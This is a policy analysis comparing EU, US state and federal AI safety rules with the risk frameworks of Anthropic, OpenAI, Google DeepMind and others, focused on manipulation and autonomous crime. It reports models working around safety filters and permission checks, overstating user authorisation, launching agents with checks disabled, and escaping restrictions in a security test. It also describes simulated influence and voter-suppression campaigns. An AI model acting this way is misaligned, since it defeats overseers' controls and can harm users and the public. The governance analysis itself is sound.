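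The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would demand more of the biggest companies than the state laws do. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed independent organisations would carry out continuing assessments of whether a very large developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines acceptable risk mitigation partly by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer would have to justify its decisions, as it must under the EU Code, and not only describe them.

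The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. According to BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new substantive duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but let states keep their consumer protection powers. The bill would probably override the framework duties in California, New York and Illinois. A state might still be able to sue a developer for misleading consumers about its tests for manipulation.

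LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Obernolte and Trahan had earlier published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that section 111 would have required large developers to publish a framework dealing with "catastrophic risk", and that other sections covered audits and whistleblowers. A temporary override like this would favour a framework with annexes, because the state lists could apply again when it expired.

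Senate negotiators have been working on their own draft, which would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic has proposed a different list of risks for federal legislation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four categories as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development. The proposal, which isn't a bill, has no separate category for manipulation or autonomous crime. Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as this proposal, and to leave states free to regulate matters such as consumer protection.

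Overriding the state laws is the most disputed part of these plans. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override state laws so broadly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress can displace state laws immediately, while the evaluation methods and qualified assessors that federal rules would rely on could take years to develop.

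If Congress acted in that order, the EU Code could for a time be the only one of these texts whose list of risks was in force. Its signatories would still have to assess manipulation, but no text would require them to name autonomous crime. A developer that had made crime a permanent heading in a single framework could keep it, while one that had put it in a US annex might be tempted to delete the annex.

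## Do developers follow the broader list or the narrower one?

The developers with the clearest public record follow the EU's broader list in the documents they write to meet their legal duties. OpenAI also names the crimes listed in the state laws. The developers' voluntary safety policies can be narrower than either list. Harmful manipulation gets more attention than autonomous crime. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published test results on manipulation, while OpenAI's legal framework covers the state-law crimes in half a sentence and sets no separate threshold for them.

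### From one document to two

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' safety measures with the EU Code. It listed one framework each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies had issued these versions between April and September that year, before any state law requiring a framework took effect.

Most frameworks of that period focused on CBRN, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Several developers added sections on harmful manipulation during 2025, and a minority covered risks such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. The report's overview doesn't mention crimes committed by an unsupervised model.

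By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a second document to cover their legal duties and kept the older one as a voluntary policy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies, found that all five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked quantitative thresholds.

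Comparing a company's voluntary policy with its legal document helps show which risks it prioritizes by choice and which it thinks it has to cover.

### Anthropic's legal document and its voluntary policy

In August 2025, Anthropic's transparency page listed thresholds under its older document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for only two subjects, CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. The Frontier Compliance Framework followed on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The table shows how Anthropic has described the risks in each document.

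| Document | Status | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, August 2025 | Voluntary | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research |
| Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Legal | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Voluntary | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Frontier Compliance Framework, July 2026 | Legal | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |

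The December description of the framework does not mention manipulation, although Anthropic had signed the EU Code months earlier and already had to assess that risk. The announcement was mainly about California, but Anthropic wrote that the framework would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic's transparency page of 23 July 2026 describes the framework in almost the same sentence, with harmful manipulation added at the end.

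Either Anthropic added manipulation to the framework between those dates, or the December announcement left it out of the summary. The first seems more likely, because the rest of the sentence hardly changed. Anthropic was also testing for manipulation before July. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of online notes, its test of whether a model can run an influence campaign first appeared in the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. That model came out before the ones Anthropic released in June 2026.

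Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is clearer about the framework's purpose, naming both SB 53 and the EU Code among the rules the framework is meant to satisfy. It describes the framework's contents as "technical and organizational protocols for systemic risk assessment and mitigation", which combines a phrase from SB 53 with the EU's term "systemic risk". Anthropic has therefore divided its documents by legal status rather than by jurisdiction.

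The voluntary policy is about much larger disasters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents, according to a footnote. The hypothetical $1.2 billion invoice fraud would probably be a catastrophic risk in California, but it would fall far short of the policy's definition.

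Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its highest priorities rather than expand it to cover every obligation. Separating the policy from Anthropic's SB 53 framework probably has a legal advantage too. The policy includes public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and industry-wide recommendations that it says it can't promise to follow alone. If these were in the framework, California's attorney general could argue that Anthropic had to comply with them.

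### Anthropic's tiers for manipulation

The Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

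Suppose a campaign has 40 infrastructure steps, such as opening accounts, inventing personal histories and tracking which posts spread. A model that could do 24 of them would exceed the Tier 1 threshold. It might reach Tier 2 if people had to step in fewer than four times, assuming Anthropic measures oversight by counting steps. The card doesn't explain how Anthropic calculates either percentage, so an outsider would struggle to repeat the classification.

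To test the model, Anthropic gave it simulated social media platforms and told it to run a campaign over several weeks. The simulation banned accounts and limited how often they could post, so the model had to adapt. In one scenario, it posed as a grassroots movement to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it looked for divisions between groups in a country and wrote emotional messages to inflame them. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 48 runs. To measure ability, it used a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests.

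At the highest difficulty, the median scores were 29.5 out of 32 for the first scenario and 28.5 for the second. Claude Mythos 5, released less than three months earlier, had scored 24 and 23.5. The new scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive.

One of Anthropic's two reasons is that the model's scores are close to the maximum, so the test no longer distinguishes well between levels of ability near the threshold. That is a good reason to build a harder test, but a weak one for doubting that the model has reached Tier 2, because a score near the maximum can understate the model's ability as easily as overstate it.

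The other, more convincing reason is that Claude also played the people the campaign was trying to influence, and real people might be harder to fool. Tier 2 depends partly on whether someone comes to trust the model and whether their change of mind lasts, and a simulation cannot establish either.

Anthropic has treated similar uncertainty about weapons differently. It wrote in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the card for its June model, that it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so it treated the model as having passed and applied the matching safeguards. For manipulation, it left the question open while strengthening its safeguards and developing a better test.

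A mistake about weapons could kill far more people, which may justify more caution there. But the EU Code requires a safety margin for every systemic risk, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why a score in the Tier 2 range didn't trigger Tier 2 safeguards. If Anthropic concluded that the model had reached Tier 2, it would also have to define a third tier, because the Code requires at least one tier that a signatory's models haven't reached.

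The same card reports more reassuring results about the model's willingness to help, which also affects the risk. The fully trained versions refused to run either campaign. Anthropic also sent the model 300 election-related requests that break the company's rules. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), the model handled 99.67% of them harmlessly. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately about 90% of the time. In one of these, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of invented campaign supporters. The model kept refusing, but in doing so it described how someone could put such a list together.

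Google DeepMind measured whether a model changed real people's opinions, but didn't ask it to run a campaign. Anthropic had a model run campaigns in a test that involved no real people, and its tiers concern how much of a campaign's human labour a model could replace. A developer that combined the two approaches would know much more than either company does now.

### Does Anthropic cover the state crimes?

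Anthropic's public descriptions of the Frontier Compliance Framework don't mention murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model, and neither does the table of contents of the September system card, a document of more than 200 pages. Anthropic could treat these crimes as part of "sabotage and loss of control". As under the EU Code, blackmail to avoid a shutdown would fit that heading better than the invoice fraud would.

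The September card does report a related test, in which Anthropic gave the model 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer. It refused 96 of them (85.71%), while Claude Opus 5 had refused 93.75%. These tasks are relevant to agents that break the law for their users, but they covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and the card doesn't give a separate figure for theft or extortion.

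Other results concern what the model does without being asked. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found rare cases in which it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These problems affected fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to finish its user's task.

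Even at a rate just below 0.01%, there could be almost 5,000 such cases a month if customers received 50 million outputs. Most would be harmless, but the state laws are concerned with the rare case in which an agent with access to a bank account makes an unauthorised transfer because that is the quickest way to finish its work. A count of workarounds doesn't measure how often that would happen.

The card covers cyberattack, the other kind of unsupervised conduct on the state list, much better than the four crimes. It has a section on attempts to hack beyond the limits of a task. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that followed the break-ins during its security tests.

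### OpenAI combines the lists

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the company's official framework under California's SB 53, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, so the two lists share one set of headings.

The four headings come from the EU Code, and the entries for cyber offence and CBRN follow its wording closely, including the references to accidents and to attacks on critical systems. OpenAI put the crimes listed in the state laws under loss of control, which it defines to include "autonomous conduct that, if conducted by a human," would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. The same entry also uses the state laws' phrase about a model that evades the controls of its developer or user.

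This document would cover the three largest of the invented events: the election campaign under manipulation, the hospital attack under cyber offence and the invoice fraud under loss of control. Of the companies' public documents discussed here, it brings the two lists together most explicitly.

OpenAI's wording omits some details. Its entry on manipulation refers to distorting behaviour but not beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers, so a model that misled a single minister would fit the Code's definition better than OpenAI's. OpenAI gives the minimum harm for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in damage, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An explosion that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would meet SB 53's minimum but not OpenAI's.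 This probably makes little practical difference, since OpenAI offers these figures as examples and elsewhere refers to catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

The list of autonomous conduct also omits unsupervised cyberattacks. OpenAI's highest cyber tier covers a model that can attack well-defended targets without human help, but the general entry concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The agent that wrecked factory machinery by guessing default passwords would therefore again be hard to classify.

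Crime is classified under loss of control, but the three tiers in that category are not a suitable way to measure it. They describe how autonomous a model is, how well it can deceive people and whether it might act without permission. At Tier 2, a model can do complex work about as well as a human expert and reliably avoid detection. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts in most complex projects and may be able to acquire resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

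None of the tiers refers to theft, extortion or violence. They could help identify a model capable of carrying out and hiding a long fraud, but they wouldn't measure how often the model steals, and they are poorly suited to cases where it commits a crime on its user's orders. OpenAI has therefore named autonomous crime and manipulation without setting a threshold for either. Its public document leaves manipulation mainly to monitoring after release.

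Another limitation is that the framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but to purely internal models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The research model that helped break into Hugging Face two months later was never meant for release. Its agents escaped their restrictions, so the internal provision arguably covered them, but OpenAI could dispute whether a model in a security test counts as deployed.

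OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules. The post presents the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach and describes the newer document as relating its practices to the EU Code. Its detailed example is cybersecurity, where OpenAI gives vetted defenders in Europe access to its most capable models. The post does not mention manipulation or crimes by agents.

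OpenAI has endorsed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. It adds hidden watermarks to images and was extending them to audio. Such labels could reduce some manipulation by helping people recognise a fake recording of a candidate, but they would do little about persuasion in a private chat.

### Google DeepMind's own list

Google DeepMind's general safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, includes an exploratory threshold for manipulation. Version 3.0 introduced the threshold on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the final EU Code came out. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models among the updated framework's additions, but not autonomous crime. Misalignment could include some of the same conduct, though probably not fraud that a model commits on its user's instructions.

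Google's list therefore resembles the EU's, but Google didn't simply copy the Code's headings. The index still recommends that Google make its thresholds measurable.

### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU Code, so it has to assess manipulation. Its public framework attracted criticism for covering too little. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December of that year, found that xAI had quantitative thresholds but a narrow range of risks, and no explanation of what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. The 2026 edition repeated the second criticism, although xAI had updated its framework by then. A number can't protect anyone if no decision depends on it.

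Meta is a useful comparison because it refused to sign the Code. It must still assess systemic risks under the AI Act, but it has not committed to treating manipulation as one of them. The December 2025 index praised Meta for having the only thresholds based on outcomes, meaning the harm that could result, but judged the point at which safeguards apply to be too high. By July 2026, Meta had described its threat modelling in more detail and added provisions on loss of control, a risk on both lists. The index mentions no similar addition for manipulation, as one would expect if the Code is the main reason other companies name it. However, one company is weak evidence, and a short review could have missed a passage on manipulation in Meta's framework.

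Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a framework from each among its twelve, but it predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy update and is a poor guide to either company's current practice. Both signed the Code and must assess manipulation for any model with systemic risk. It is also unclear whether the state laws cover them.

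### How the companies compare

The classifications below are based on public material. "Both lists" means a company names the four EU risks and the state crimes, even if it sets no threshold for some of them.

| Company | Main documents | Harmful manipulation | Autonomous crime | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One legal, one voluntary | Named, without a tier | Named under loss of control, without its own tier | Both lists |
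| Anthropic | One legal, one voluntary | Two tiers, with test results | Not named in its public descriptions | EU list, provisionally |
| Google DeepMind | General safety policy | Exploratory threshold, with test results | Possibly covered in part by misalignment | Own list, close to the EU's |
| xAI | General safety policy | Must assess it as a signatory; public coverage unclear | Unclear | Own list, apparently narrower |
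| Meta | General safety policy | No commitment under the Code; public coverage unclear | Unclear | Own list |
| Microsoft and Amazon | One published framework each on METR's list | Must assess it as signatories | Unclear | Too little current evidence |

No company in the table clearly follows the state list alone. Anthropic came closest in December 2025, when its description of its framework named only risks that both lists share. But that description used the EU's broader term "cyber offense" and didn't mention the four crimes.

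OpenAI has the broader list, but Anthropic has gone further in measuring manipulation. OpenAI's document has no number for staff to check before they release a model that can run an influence campaign.

### Why do companies name manipulation but neglect crime?

Anthropic and OpenAI probably name manipulation as a risk because the law requires them to. Both name it in the documents they wrote for regulators but leave it out of the voluntary policies that set their own priorities. Anthropic also left it out of the four categories in its proposal for a federal law, according to The Next Web. Each company's view of the danger presumably stays the same from one document to the next, so it wouldn't explain the difference.

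The timing supports this. OpenAI published its legal framework about two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and Anthropic's revised description was online ten days before. The Code's duties had applied for most of a year by then, so the prospect of enforcement may have mattered more than the duties themselves. But a publication date doesn't show when a company began the work, and either company could have covered manipulation earlier in a confidential document for the AI Office.

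Google is a partial exception because its general policy covers manipulation. It had signed the Code before it added the manipulation threshold, so it was under some legal pressure when it made that decision. Its researchers also had a practical way to study manipulation with real participants, which made a threshold easier to adopt.

Developers give the crimes listed in state law less attention than manipulation, even though SB 53 is a statute with penalties and the Code is voluntary. The likely reason is that the Code requires measurable tiers for each specified risk, while California doesn't require a threshold for each kind of harm. A company can therefore mention crime briefly, or treat it as part of a wider heading, and argue that it has complied.

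The lack of an accepted test also matters. Developers can borrow methods from a large body of research on persuasion, but for autonomous crime they have only a few simulations. Even when tests exist, a developer may not set a threshold. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, so it presumably had some way of assessing it, but it later stopped tracking it.

Cost affects which tests developers run more than which risks they list, because adding a heading for a risk costs almost nothing. Google's manipulation studies needed thousands of participants. Anthropic's test was cheaper because it needed only simulated campaigns, which a company can repeat for every new model, but its result was inconclusive. Testing for autonomous crime could be more expensive than either, because a developer would need many runs to detect very low rates of it.

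A wish for good publicity probably influenced when Anthropic acted and how openly. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It also used the announcement to argue for a federal transparency law. But a wish for good publicity doesn't explain why Anthropic later named manipulation in its framework, and it would seem to discourage publishing scores that suggest a model can run a voter suppression campaign almost unaided.

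Anthropic included two manipulation tiers with percentages in the framework it uses for SB 53. This also weakens the theory that legal caution might lead companies to keep precise promises about manipulation out of any document California can enforce. OpenAI's text fits that theory better, since the company calls its approach exploratory and reserves the right to change it substantially.

### What might the unpublished EU frameworks contain?

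A company that doesn't mention manipulation in public may still assess it in the full framework it gives the AI Office. The French developer Mistral, for example, signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade for its safety framework and urged it to publish a full one. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have a framework that reviewers can't see.

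OpenAI's full EU framework could likewise contain a manipulation tier that the public summary leaves out. A finished tier seems unlikely, because OpenAI says in the summary that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a provisional tier, or explained why it doesn't have one yet.

The omission of autonomous crime is more informative, because the state laws require large developers to publish their frameworks. If a company's published SB 53 framework had no passage that could cover extortion or theft by an agent, the company couldn't say that the missing text was in a document it gave only to EU regulators. It could argue that a general commitment to assess every catastrophic risk, as California defines the term, already includes those crimes. Such a commitment might satisfy the statute, but it wouldn't tell staff what to test before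 they release an agent that can move customers' money.
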